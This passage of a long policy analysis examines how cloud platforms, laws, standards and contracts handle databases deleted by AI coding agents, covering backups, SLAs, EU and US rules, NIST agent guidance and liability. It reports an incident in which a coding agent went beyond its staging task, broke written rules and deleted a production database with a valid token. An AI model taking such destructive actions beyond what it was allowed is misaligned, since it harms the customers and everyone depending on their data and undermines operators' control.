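AWS's managed database service, RDS, offers several protections, but the caller can decline most of them. Deletion protection is on by default for databases created in the web console, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* says an API caller must either name a final snapshot or explicitly skip it, and that RDS deletes automated backups unless the caller asks to keep them. The final snapshot never expires, but retained automated backups eventually do, according to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*. An agent could therefore delete a database without leaving a final snapshot by adding one option to its command.

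Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL backups overview* explains that retained backups remain available independently of a database after it is deleted, but the customer has to choose this protection or take a final backup before the deletion. Huawei Cloud's *Will Backups Be Retained After My GaussDB Instance Is Deleted?* (2025) says that Huawei instead keeps backups that customers made themselves and deletes the automated ones.

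Tencent Cloud creates a final backup automatically, charges nothing for it and doesn't let the customer delete it. ScyllaDB lets customers of its cloud database keep backups for up to 60 days after deletion or choose to keep none. By contrast, Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that the operation "cannot be undone", and Supabase's *Database Backups* says the same about deleting a project, because the backups are deleted with it.

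| Platform | What remains by default |
|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | A final backup for eight days |
| AWS RDS | A final snapshot, unless the caller skips it. Support may be able to help for up to six days |
| Railway | The deleted volume for 48 hours |
| ScyllaDB Cloud | Backups for one day |
| Huawei GaussDB | Backups that the customer made manually |
| Google Cloud SQL | Backups that the customer chose to retain |
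| Supabase | Nothing after the deletion of a project |
| Akamai | Nothing after the deletion of a volume |

How long a platform keeps backups of a live database often depends on how much the customer pays. Supabase keeps daily backups for 7 days on its Pro plan, 14 on Team and up to 30 on Enterprise. Netlify keeps scheduled database backups for 3 days on its free plan and 30 on its two most expensive plans, according to its *Backup and recovery* documentation.

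Supabase is unusually clear about RPO. Customers with daily backups could lose up to 24 hours of data, or up to two minutes with the PITR add-on. Supabase gives no RTO, but says that larger databases take longer to restore and that the project is offline during the restore. Railway estimates that restoring a snapshot takes between a few seconds and a few minutes, which is useful for planning but isn't a commitment.

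### Why uptime guarantees don't cover deletions

Supabase's two-minute RPO is a target, and customers get no remedy if Supabase misses it. An SLA provides a remedy, usually a service credit that reduces a future bill.

Most SLAs cover uptime, the share of the month when a service is available. AWS's *Amazon RDS Service Level Agreement* (2024) sets the threshold at 99.5 per cent for a single database and 99.95 per cent for one spread over several data centres. Supabase's *Service Level Agreement* sets it at 99.9 per cent, but only for Enterprise customers.

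Suppose a database costs $200 a month and is unavailable for 30 hours in a 30-day month. Its uptime is

(720 − 30) ÷ 720 = 95.8%

If the outage qualified, AWS would credit 25 per cent, or $50, and Supabase 30 per cent, or $60. Upsun (2025), a smaller hosting company, offers up to 50 per cent, but only when uptime falls below 97 per cent. None of these amounts would pay for a day of rebuilding bookings by hand.

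An outage that followed a deletion with a valid token probably wouldn't qualify anyway. AWS excludes unavailability that results from "any voluntary actions or inactions from you", and a customer would struggle to argue that a command sent with their own credential wasn't their action. AWS also counts a database as fully available for any part of the month when it isn't running, which on a literal reading includes the time after it is deleted.

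Supabase's uptime promise excludes outages caused by customers changing a database's structure, deleting stored files, or losing or compromising access tokens. These exclusions make sense because uptime is supposed to measure the platform's reliability. An emptied database can also accept connections all day without counting as down, so a promise of 99.9 per cent uptime does not protect customers against data loss.

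Even the SLA for AWS's dedicated backup service covers only uptime, which doesn't guarantee that a particular backup exists or that a restoration will finish by a certain time.

Smaller customers often have no SLA. After Railway's major outage on 19 May 2026, youngsuk-kim asked for credits or a refund in *Formal Request for Compensation Regarding the Recent Service Outage*. Staff replied that credits were part of the Enterprise SLA and that they couldn't issue them on the Pro plan. An earlier automated reply had recommended a tier that required $5,000 in monthly spending.

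A guaranteed response time isn't a commitment to recovery either. Supabase aims to send its first reply to an urgent request within one hour for Enterprise customers and 24 hours for Team customers. The Team target is six times as long as a 4-hour recovery time objective (RTO), and it covers only the first reply.

### What a recovery commitment should include

Without a published commitment, customers can't predict whether a platform will help after a mistaken deletion. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, the Railway customer antjanlaban deleted the wrong production volume with the same API command, according to *Postgress volume lost*. Railway staff said the deletion was immediate and permanent. Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS also received discouraging answers at first, but that Railway then recovered its data. The cases may have differed technically, and Railway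 may have had no usable copy of antjanlaban's volume, but neither customer could have known that in advance.

In August, jguilhermesl reported in *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore* that they had emptied a production database through the Prisma mistake described earlier. Railway's automated reply said, "We don't recover data lost to user-initiated actions." This promise is poor but clear, and a customer who sees it before losing anything knows to arrange separate backups.

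A recovery commitment should cover deletions made with a valid token and specify when the recovery time objective (RTO) starts. The fairest starting point is when the customer reports the loss, since the platform can't respond before then, but the RTO must include any time spent waiting for support.

Seven days is a more sensible default retention period than 48 hours. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte a month for bucket storage, so keeping 100 gigabytes for another week would cost about 35 cents. Disks for live databases cost more than buckets, but the platform could move deleted data to cheaper storage. Ordinary tokens should not be able to shorten the retention period, because an agent could then delete the volume and end the period early.

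Restoration times are harder to promise because a large database takes longer to copy than a small one. A platform could measure restorations at several sizes and publish a recovery time objective (RTO) for each. It could offer a 24-hour recovery point objective (RPO) by default, meaning it aims to lose no more than the last 24 hours of data, and charge for point-in-time recovery (PITR). Customers would know these targets when they buy, but they would still have to decide how much loss their business can tolerate.

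### Undo systems for agents

Researchers have also tried to make agents' own actions reversible. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan, Clark and colleagues (2025) built a group of agents that diagnose and repair faults in cloud services. The system checks whether an attempted repair has made the service worse and, if so, undoes it and tries another. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents.

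This result suggests that undo can make agents more useful as well as safer, since they can try a repair without committing to it. But the test measured repaired faults, not recovered customer data, and the method depends on allowing only actions that the system can reverse. That rules out permanently deleting a volume unless the platform provides a way to undo it.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that takes a snapshot of the file system before an agent acts and restores it if the actions fail. The prototype rolled back every failed state in its tests and added about 1.8 seconds, or 14.5 per cent, to each transaction. The test was small and used a small model, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the method would handle more varied work. The snapshot also covers only the agent's own machine, so restoring it won't bring back a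 remote database that the agent asked a hosting platform to delete.

### What recovery can't undo

Restoring a database can't unsend an email or make leaked information secret again. A company can refund a payment, but the customer may already have incurred an overdraft fee. A restored database can also be out of sync with outside services that kept running, as PocketOS found when Stripe billed customers who were missing from the restored copy.

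Restoring a backup can trigger new actions. When a customer restores a Supabase backup into a new project, the copy includes any extensions that run scheduled jobs or contact other services. Supabase advises customers to turn these off after the copy finishes, because the new project might otherwise send messages that the original has already sent. Supabase's database backups also leave out files in its separate storage service, so restoring one doesn't bring back deleted photographs or documents.

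Keeping more history costs money, though how much depends on the method. Supabase charges $100 a month for seven days of point-in-time recovery and $400 for 28. Delayed deletion can also inconvenience customers. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous Railway user on the free plan couldn't redeploy an application because a deleted volume still counted towards their volume limit. A platform could avoid this by excluding volumes awaiting deletion from the limit.

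Longer retention can also conflict with privacy law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. The organisation must do so without undue delay and normally has one month to report what it has done. A seven-day soft delete fits within that month, but a backup that nobody can alter for a year is much harder to reconcile with an erasure request.

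Britain's data protection regulator accepts that erased data may stay in backups until the backups expire, if the organisation doesn't use the data for anything else and tells the person what will happen. If the organisation restores such a backup, it has to repeat the erasures made since, so it needs a record of them that the restoration won't overwrite. An organisation can instead encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request. This allows erasure without altering the backup, but it gives an agent with access to the keys another way to destroy data permanently.

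A backup offers little assurance until someone has restored it. Railway recommends restoring an export into a temporary database, comparing it with production and timing the process, so that the customer knows how long recovery takes and how old the restored data is. In *PITR restore drill fails*, dti13 tried this in June 2026 and twice failed to create a restored copy. In *Postgres PITR "No coverage yet" after >1 hour*, thibault-ml had received a similar error that month, although Railway's message said such errors were usually temporary. Both customers had turned on point-in-time recovery (PITR) and were lucky to discover the problem while their original databases still worked.

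## What do laws, standards and official guidance already require?

The main cybersecurity laws of the EU, the UK and the US don't explicitly require a platform to issue narrowly scoped tokens, to hold a customer's deletion request for approval, or to restore anything deleted using the customer's own credentials. Several do require platforms to restrict access to their own systems and keep backups, or put similar duties on the customer. Official guidance from 2026 recommends narrow access and human approval specifically for agents, but it is voluntary, and most of it addresses the organisation that runs the agent.

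### What European law asks of cloud providers

The EU's second directive on network and information security, NIS2, covers cloud platforms most directly. Its central duty, quoted in NCSC Ireland's *NIS2 Draft Risk Management Measures Guidance*, requires companies to take proportionate measures to manage risks to the systems they use and to "prevent or minimise the impact of incidents on recipients of their services".

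NIS2 applies to most cloud providers with at least 50 staff, and to smaller ones whose turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to put it into national law, and many were late. The maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for large cloud providers, and at least €7 million or 1.4 per cent for medium-sized ones, whichever is higher in each case. A hosting start-up with 30 staff and turnover below €10 million falls outside the directive, even if thousands of businesses keep their databases there.

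The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out detailed measures for meeting the general duty, covering cloud providers, data centres and several other digital services. NCSC Ireland explains that these measures are the same across the EU.

The regulation's annex requires a provider to keep backup copies outside the network of the system they protect, control access to them, plan recovery times, set retention periods and regularly test whether it can restore the data. Snapshots on the same volume as the data would not satisfy this, but separate copies like Railway's disaster backups might. The annex does not require the provider to tell customers its planned recovery times, or to meet them when a customer's own credential caused the loss. A platform that holds a good copy of a deleted database could therefore comply even if the customer waits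 two days to learn that the copy exists.

The annex also requires providers to grant access according to least privilege, the principle that a credential should permit only what its task requires. This duty concerns access to the provider's own systems by its staff, suppliers and other software. A regulator could argue that a customer's API token also gives access to those systems. But the duty is hard to apply to that token because the customer decides what it is for, and the annex doesn't specify which token types providers must offer.

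Under NIS2, any event that compromises the availability of stored data can be an incident, even without an attacker. This arguably includes a deletion by an agent with a valid token. However, providers have to report only significant incidents. For a cloud service, the regulation's tests for significance include a complete outage of more than 30 minutes and a direct loss to the provider of more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. A customer's lost database would rarely meet these tests, so regulators may never hear about cases like PocketOS.

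The UK still relies on its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require cloud providers of similar size to manage security risks and plan for business continuity. The maximum fine is £17 million. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, proposed to extend the regime to data centres and managed service providers and to raise the maximum fine to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It did not propose rules on customers' tokens or mistaken deletions.

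### Personal data and the duty to restore it

The GDPR includes a duty to restore personal data as well as a duty to erase it. Since May 2018, Article 32 has required appropriate security from both the organisation that decides how to use personal data and any company that processes it on that organisation's behalf, as a hosting platform usually does. Where appropriate, both must be able to restore access to the data "in a timely manner" after a physical or technical incident. They must also consider the risk of accidental destruction. Fines can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, and small platforms are not exempt.

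The GDPR's requirement to be able to restore personal data is probably the broadest recovery duty in EU law, because most production databases contain personal data. It sets no deadline and doesn't settle whether the platform or the customer must keep the backup. The platform could also argue that it was following the customer's instructions. The GDPR generally requires it to process personal data only on those instructions, and a deletion request with a valid token looks like one. The customer would reply that the agent had no authority to give it.

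### How far "secure by default" reaches

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to regulating a platform's defaults. According to the text in cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, manufacturers must supply products "with a secure by default configuration". They can agree otherwise with a business customer only if the product is tailor-made, which a menu of tokens shown to every customer is not.

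The Act covers hardware and software products, so it clearly applies to a coding tool that people install on their computers. Whether it applies to a hosting platform is much less certain. *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), a paper by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, notes that the Act's recitals purport to exclude cloud services, but its wording could still include them.

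The uncertainty comes from the Act's treatment of remote data processing. The Act counts this processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the software that does it and the product could not perform one of its functions without the processing. Railway's command-line program seems to meet this test, because customers install it on their own machines and it can't create or delete anything without Railway's API. DataGuidance, a legal research service, notes that the Act's definition of a manufacturer includes companies that supply products free of charge, so giving the program away wouldn't necessarily exempt Railway.

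On that argument, the part of the API that deletes volumes belongs to a product and needs secure defaults. The counterargument is that Railway sells hosting, which the recitals leave to NIS2, and that the command-line program is only one way to reach that hosting. The European Commission addressed the question in its draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026). Sorena's *remote data processing solutions*, a vendor's summary of the March draft, says that the answer depends on the case and that the Act doesn't cover a product's entire cloud infrastructure. A platform could therefore have a secure-by-default duty for its deletion API but not for the machines that store the data.

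A court would then have to decide what counts as secure. An account-wide token that the customer gets by selecting "No workspace" is unlikely to count. But the Act ties its requirements to the manufacturer's assessment of cybersecurity risks and requires protection from *unauthorised* access, and the platform can argue that a valid token is authorisation. The Act also requires manufacturers to let users easily and permanently remove their data, but has no provision for recovering it after a mistake. A platform could delay deletion and still meet this requirement if it did eventually delete the data.

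Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, but the main duties in the Act as adopted don't apply until 11 December 2027. From then, manufacturers that breach the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Customers in finance and healthcare

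The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the clearest law on recovery, but it mainly binds the customer. Since 17 January 2025, banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms have had to set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function, and to keep and test backups. When a firm restores data with its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the ones that failed.

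DORA also covers the other two safeguards. A firm must limit access to what legitimate work requires, and it must have changes to its computer systems tested, assessed and approved. A bank whose agent deletes a production database without anyone's approval would therefore face difficulty with its supervisor. The bank has to arrange the approval itself, since DORA doesn't require its cloud provider to hold the deletion request until someone approves it.

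Platforms take on some duties through contracts. A financial firm's contract with a technology supplier must describe service levels, cover data protection, and require the supplier to help with incidents involving its service, either at no extra charge or at a price agreed beforehand. Grigorev, by contrast, had to buy a higher support tier while his database was missing. If the supplier supports critical or important functions, the contract must also set precise performance targets, and the supplier must maintain and test contingency plans.

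A small hosting company can avoid these terms by not selling to financial firms. The EU's financial supervisors also directly oversee the largest providers, and in November 2025 they named AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the first critical suppliers. They can impose daily penalties on a critical supplier that refuses to provide information or submit to an inspection. Penalties for financial firms depend on national law.

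The US has no general federal cybersecurity law for cloud platforms, and the most relevant exception is healthcare. The security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires healthcare organisations to keep retrievable exact copies of electronic health records and have procedures to restore lost data. The rule has applied directly to their suppliers since 2013, and the US health department treats a cloud provider that stores such records as a supplier even if it can't read them. Violations can lead to civil penalties. In January 2025, the department proposed requiring procedures to restore critical systems within 72 hours, compared with the four-hour objective in the PocketOS example.

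New York's cybersecurity rules require financial firms to limit each user's access rights to what their job needs. Firms must also maintain backups that can restore important operations, and protect those backups from unauthorised changes or destruction. The state's financial regulator can fine firms that don't comply. Like DORA, these rules set requirements for the customer, which must then find a platform that lets it meet them.

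### Why the AI Act does little here

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. A platform that only receives an agent's request does neither. If it offers its own agent, as Railway and Replit do, it becomes a provider, but that alone doesn't make it subject to the Act's stricter duties.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include human oversight and the ability to stop the system, but they don't yet apply. Ordinary coding work is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though an agent that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure might be. Even once the duties apply, they won't require the owner of a deletion API to ask for confirmation.

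Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to assess and reduce systemic risks. These are risks of large-scale harm across the EU, so the loss of one company's bookings would not normally qualify.

### Standards written before coding agents

ISO/IEC 27017, a voluntary standard from 2015, is one of the closest matches to the three safeguards. It adapts general security controls to cloud services and gives separate advice to providers and customers. Under the standard, providers should let customers restrict access to the service's functions and data. They should also tell customers how long they keep backups, how they test them and how long a restoration takes.

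The same standard identifies deleting virtual servers as an operation that can cause unrecoverable damage. It advises customers to document such operations and have a supervisor monitor them. This is weaker protection than having the platform hold each deletion request until somebody approves it, but it shows that the industry recognised the danger long before AI agents could delete servers. Platforms are not legally required to adopt the standard, and companies do so because auditors or customers ask for it.

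NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, includes a stricter form of confirmation that requires two authorised people to approve the destruction of backups. This control is optional, and NIST leaves it out of its standard selections for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Least privilege is in the moderate and high selections, and backup is in all three. A cloud service generally has to meet a version of these selections before US federal agencies can use it. The requirements protect federal data and don't extend to a platform's other customers.

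### The 2026 guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, a week after the PocketOS deletion, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. In its summary of the main recommendations, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) advises organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

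The guide itself is more exact, advising organisations to limit permissions to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". The advice is quoted in *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, an article by Zuplo, which sells API management software. It is nearly the same as the scoped-credential obligation examined here, except that it is addressed to the organisation using the agent. PocketOS could not have followed it with the tokens Railway offered.

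The agencies recommend keeping a person involved in high-risk actions, according to the trade publication Enterprise Security Tech. They also advise organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks and give them more autonomy as controls improve. An organisation can follow this advice using only prompts in the coding tool.

Many organisations seem unable to apply even the basic controls. Zuplo cites a survey by the security vendor Kiteworks in which 63 per cent could not confine agents to their intended purpose and 60 per cent could not quickly stop one that misbehaved. Both companies sell products in this area, so the figures are weak evidence of the exact scale of the problem. Zuplo says that neither the guide nor NIST's work on agent identity is binding on most teams.

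On 15 September, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. Unusually, they address cloud providers as well as US federal agencies. According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, they emphasise checking tokens, controlling them from issue to expiry, designing systems securely and monitoring them continuously. The guidelines aim to keep tokens from attackers, and NIST doesn't present them as protection against an agent that uses a valid token for the wrong job.

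### Practices for incidents during training and testing

On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during agent training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov describes them as guidance for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because an executive order changed the term that federal agencies use.

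A legal analysis in the National Law Review calls the document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents, although the six agencies had done so in May. The analysis also explains the document's new category, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the policies or controls that define its task. The category excludes actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking.

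The PocketOS deletion would probably fit the definition, because the agent went outside its staging task and, by Crane's account, broke written rules. Grigorev's case is harder to classify, because he let the agent run the command and so arguably instructed the action. The definition therefore leaves out some damaging mistakes in which a person approved a deletion without understanding it.

The practices recommend least-privilege access and advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They also recommend that an organisation's leaders be satisfied with the risk before a training run, evaluation or deployment begins. One assessment can cover several runs, so the leaders approve the start of the agent's work, not each deletion.

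The document uses "recovery" in an unusual sense, to mean making the agent safer to restart. The National Law Review describes steps for rebuilding the agent's environment from verified copies, checking the monitors and confirming that stronger controls would have caught the incident. These steps don't restore a database that the agent deleted from someone else's platform.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving out identity, API tokens and the people whose systems an agent damages. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells cloud incident response, so he has a commercial interest in the owners of affected systems. He is right that the practices are mainly instructions for an agent's operator, but they do call for operators to notify parties whose systems an agent compromised, including those that weren't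 its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with those parties' incident responders. They also say operators should revoke any credentials the agent accessed.

Affected owners lack advice on limiting the damage before the operator contacts them. At PocketOS, the operator and the owner of the data were the same company, so notifying the owner would have achieved nothing. Crane needed an answer from Railway, but the practices include few steps for a hosting platform in that position.

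### NIST's tenets for agent identity

NIST's most relevant guidance is also its newest. On 27 October, it published ten tenets for agent identity in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a blog post written with three colleagues. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. These parts bear on scope and approval:

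- Every agent has an identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and an organisation can trace it to whoever launched it.
- The agent's access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- A person becomes involved when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what the agent is permitted to do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- The agent's actions go into a record that the agent can't alter.

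Separating permission from the agent's decisions would change a platform like Railway more than the other tenets would. Under this tenet, something outside the model has to decide whether a command may run, and it has to decide the same way every time for the same request. Biometric Update reports NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

The tenets cover agents used by businesses and by consumers. They are meant to work together, with each organisation applying them according to the risk of its transactions. They have no legal force. They concern identity and access, so they don't cover how long a platform should keep deleted data.

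NIST admits that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which NIST published in February 2026, suggests one reason by asking how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need. It also asks how an agent might convey what it intends to do, which a person needs to know before approving the action.

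More than 600 responses did not settle the matter. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme and co-wrote the tenets, said that standards are usually much more mature when his agency starts this kind of project. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that most respondents wanted to adapt existing standards, while a smaller group wanted new ones.

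The admission doesn't justify broad tokens, though. NIST wrote in its August post that tightly scoped tokens, restricted to a particular service, are possible today. DigitalOcean and Supabase already offer tokens limited to specific operations. Choosing the right permissions for a task that changes as the agent works is still unsolved, but a platform can stop a domain token from deleting volumes without solving that problem.

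NIST plans to test the tenets with commercial products and publish a practice guide with example designs. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, David Soto, security chief at the cybersecurity company Trellix, called the US government's efforts "barely starting". He would prefer that the government amend existing rules to clarify how they apply to agents. This seems feasible for least privilege and backups, where rules exist and only their application to customers' agents is unclear. Rules on confirmation would need more new wording.

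### Where the gap lies

In the table, "binding" means that someone has a legal duty related to the safeguard, even if that duty doesn't meet the full definition of the obligation.

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Scoped credentials | Confirmation | Recovery commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 and its implementing regulation | Medium-sized and large cloud providers | Binding for access to the provider's own systems | Silent | Binding on backups, silent on promises to customers |
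| UK NIS Regulations 2018 | Medium-sized and large cloud providers | Binding in general terms | Silent | Binding in general terms |
| GDPR | Organisations that process personal data, including platforms | Binding in general terms | Silent | Binding for personal data, without a deadline |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software | Binding from December 2027, if the API is part of a product | Silent | Silent |
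| DORA | Financial firms, and suppliers through contracts | Binding on the firm | Binding on the firm, for changes to its systems | Binding on the firm |
| AI Act | Mainly providers and deployers of AI | Silent | Silent on platforms | Silent |
| HIPAA security rule | Healthcare organisations and their suppliers | Binding for health records | Silent | Binding for health records |
| New York financial rules | Financial firms | Binding on the firm | Silent | Binding on the firm |
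| ISO/IEC 27017 | Cloud providers and customers | Voluntary | Voluntary, as supervision by the customer | Voluntary |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal systems, including cloud services they use | Binding for moderate- and high-impact systems | Voluntary | Binding on backups |
| Six-agency guidance | Organisations that adopt agents | Voluntary | Voluntary | Silent in CISA's summary |
| NIST token guidelines | Federal agencies and cloud providers | Voluntary | Silent | Silent |
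| October practices | Organisations that train and evaluate agents | Voluntary | Silent on individual deletions | Silent on restoring customers' data |
| NIST's design tenets | Organisations that build agent identity systems | Voluntary | Voluntary | Silent |

Confirmation has the least legal support. DORA's requirement to approve changes applies to the financial firm, and no instrument in the table requires a platform to get a person's confirmation before carrying out a customer's deletion request. For credentials, the law requires platforms and some customers to limit access to their own systems, but it doesn't clearly require platforms to offer the narrowly scoped tokens those customers need to comply.

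Recovery has the most binding rules, but they mostly require an organisation to be able to restore data, not to tell customers what it will restore or how quickly. Since September 2025, the EU Data Act has required cloud contracts to give customers who switch provider at least 30 days to retrieve their data after the switch, but it sets no such period for a customer who stays and whose agent deletes a database.

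## Who bears the loss today, and would liability be enough?

Most of the loss falls on the customer whose data the agent deleted and on the people who depend on that customer. Platforms and AI companies exclude or cap much of their liability, and the latter group usually has no contract with them. Liability would give a platform a strong reason to add safeguards only if the platform had to pay for everyone's losses and couldn't use its terms to avoid paying. The bills proposed in the US Congress target AI developers and the operators of agents, and the EU's new product liability rules don't cover business data.

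### Following the loss along the chain

When PocketOS lost its bookings, each party's most obvious claim was against the company it had paid. A driver without a car could complain to the rental firm, the rental firm to PocketOS, and PocketOS to Railway or Cursor. Crane used Anthropic's model through Cursor, so Anthropic was one step further removed.

| Who loses | Possible claim against | Main obstacle |
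|---|---|---|
| Driver | Rental firm | The loss may be too small to pursue |
| Rental firm | PocketOS | Any limits in PocketOS's own terms |
| Rental firm | Railway | No contract between them |
| PocketOS | Railway | Liability caps, and the valid token |
| PocketOS | Cursor or Anthropic | Terms that put the risk of the agent's actions on the customer |

Blaming the agent doesn't change who bears the loss. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the law firm Dickinson Wright, cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency. This influential summary of US law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. PocketOS therefore couldn't have defended itself against a rental firm by saying that the model did it, and Railway could argue that the deletion request was PocketOS's own.

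A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that they could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable, according to Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026). The ruling concerned what a business owes an outsider who relied on its tool and doesn't determine how the business and its suppliers should divide the cost.

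A rental firm would also have trouble suing Railway directly, because US courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss when the claimant suffered no injury or property damage and had no contract with the defendant.

PocketOS had a contract with Railway, and another customer had suffered a similar loss eleven days earlier, which was evidence that the danger was foreseeable. But a valid liability cap limits what even a careless company has to pay.

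Customers have a stronger claim when the platform has made a specific promise. In 2023, a French commercial court ordered the hosting company OVHcloud to compensate a customer whose server and backups burned in the same fire, because the contract had promised physically separate backups. A platform that publishes a recovery commitment therefore exposes itself to claims it can now avoid by not making one.

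### What the terms of service provide

AWS's standard customer agreement limits the company's liability to what the customer paid for the service during the previous 12 months, and excludes liability for the value of the customer's content. Google Cloud's standard terms also have a 12-month cap. Under a cap like this, a customer that pays $200 a month and loses $40,000 could recover at most $2,400, even if it proved that the platform was at fault. Large companies can often negotiate a higher cap, but a start-up that accepts the terms online can't.

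Other clauses make the customer responsible for the request itself. In a notice of new terms reposted on a web-hosting forum, the hosting company Vercel tells customers that "actions taken by Authorized Users are bound to you". It's debatable whether an agent that finds a token in a file is an authorised user. Anthropic's terms for schools avoid that argument by making the customer responsible for "all activity under its account".

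Companies that supply agents also warn customers about what the agents may do. Anthropic's API terms include the sentence "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended", according to *Provision record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to legal terms. In November, OpenAI revised its terms for a new product that gives businesses their own chatbots, but the revised version still releases OpenAI from claims arising from a business's agent, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*.

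Dickinson Wright also describes a major AI provider, which it doesn't name, whose updated Commercial Terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The provider is almost certainly Meta, whose Commercial Terms use the same phrase and took effect on 30 October 2026. Under those terms, customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of the AI features, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*.

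Meta's terms apply to advertising, Facebook Pages and WhatsApp Business accounts, so they wouldn't affect a database on Railway. Meta's separate terms for its business agents go further. Customers must indemnify Meta, paying its legal costs and losses when somebody sues over their use of an agent, and Meta excludes liability for lost profits and revenue. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta acquired, users are solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

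Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, an article by British lawyers, finds that suppliers of agents rarely guarantee how an agent will behave. They more often promise to follow "good industry practice" in developing it, which the article suggests might include starting with tightly restricted agents. That standard rises as the industry improves. If a hosting contract made the same promise, a platform that didn't let customers limit access tokens to particular operations would find that omission harder to defend now that DigitalOcean and Supabase offer such tokens.

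### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply?

Economists who study law often ask which party could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider. If the law makes the cheapest cost avoider pay for accidents, that party has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and others do not need to pay for less efficient precautions.

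Judge Learned Hand used a related test in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its mooring. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost is less than the expected harm:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a safeguard costs a platform $300,000 a year and prevents five losses. Each loss would have cost the platform $10,000, its customer $40,000 and the people who depend on that customer $100,000. These figures are invented, but the pattern resembles the PocketOS case, where one deletion disrupted many rental businesses.

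| Whose losses count | Saved each year | Worth $300,000? | Losses the safeguard must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's | $50,000 | No | 30 |
| The platform's and its customers' | $250,000 | No | 6 |
| Everyone's | $750,000 | Yes | 2 |

A platform that considered only its own costs would reject the safeguard, although society would gain $450,000 a year from it. Customers wouldn't solve the problem by paying more for a safer platform, because they would gain only $200,000 in total. That amount plus the platform's own saving would still be $50,000 less than the safeguard's cost.

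Liability would change the platform's decision only if the platform had to pay enough. With a cap of $2,400 for each customer, five losses would cost the platform 5 × ($10,000 + $2,400), or $62,000, so it would still reject the safeguard. Removing the cap but letting only direct customers claim for their own losses would raise that cost to $250,000, which is still too little to change the decision. If everyone could claim, the safeguard would pay for itself once the platform had to compensate about 36 per cent of the losses that others suffered.

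A rental firm might also recover its losses from PocketOS, which could then include them in a claim against Railway. But a liability cap or an exclusion of lost profits in any of those contracts would stop the claim from going further.

The example probably overstates the benefit to society somewhat, because some of one company's losses are another's gains. If a driver finds no booking at one rental desk and rents from the firm next door, the second firm earns the revenue the first loses. Only the driver's trouble and the extra work are losses to society as a whole. Courts would normally base damages on the claimant's loss and ignore the rival's profit, so full liability could make a platform spend more on some precautions than they are worth to society.

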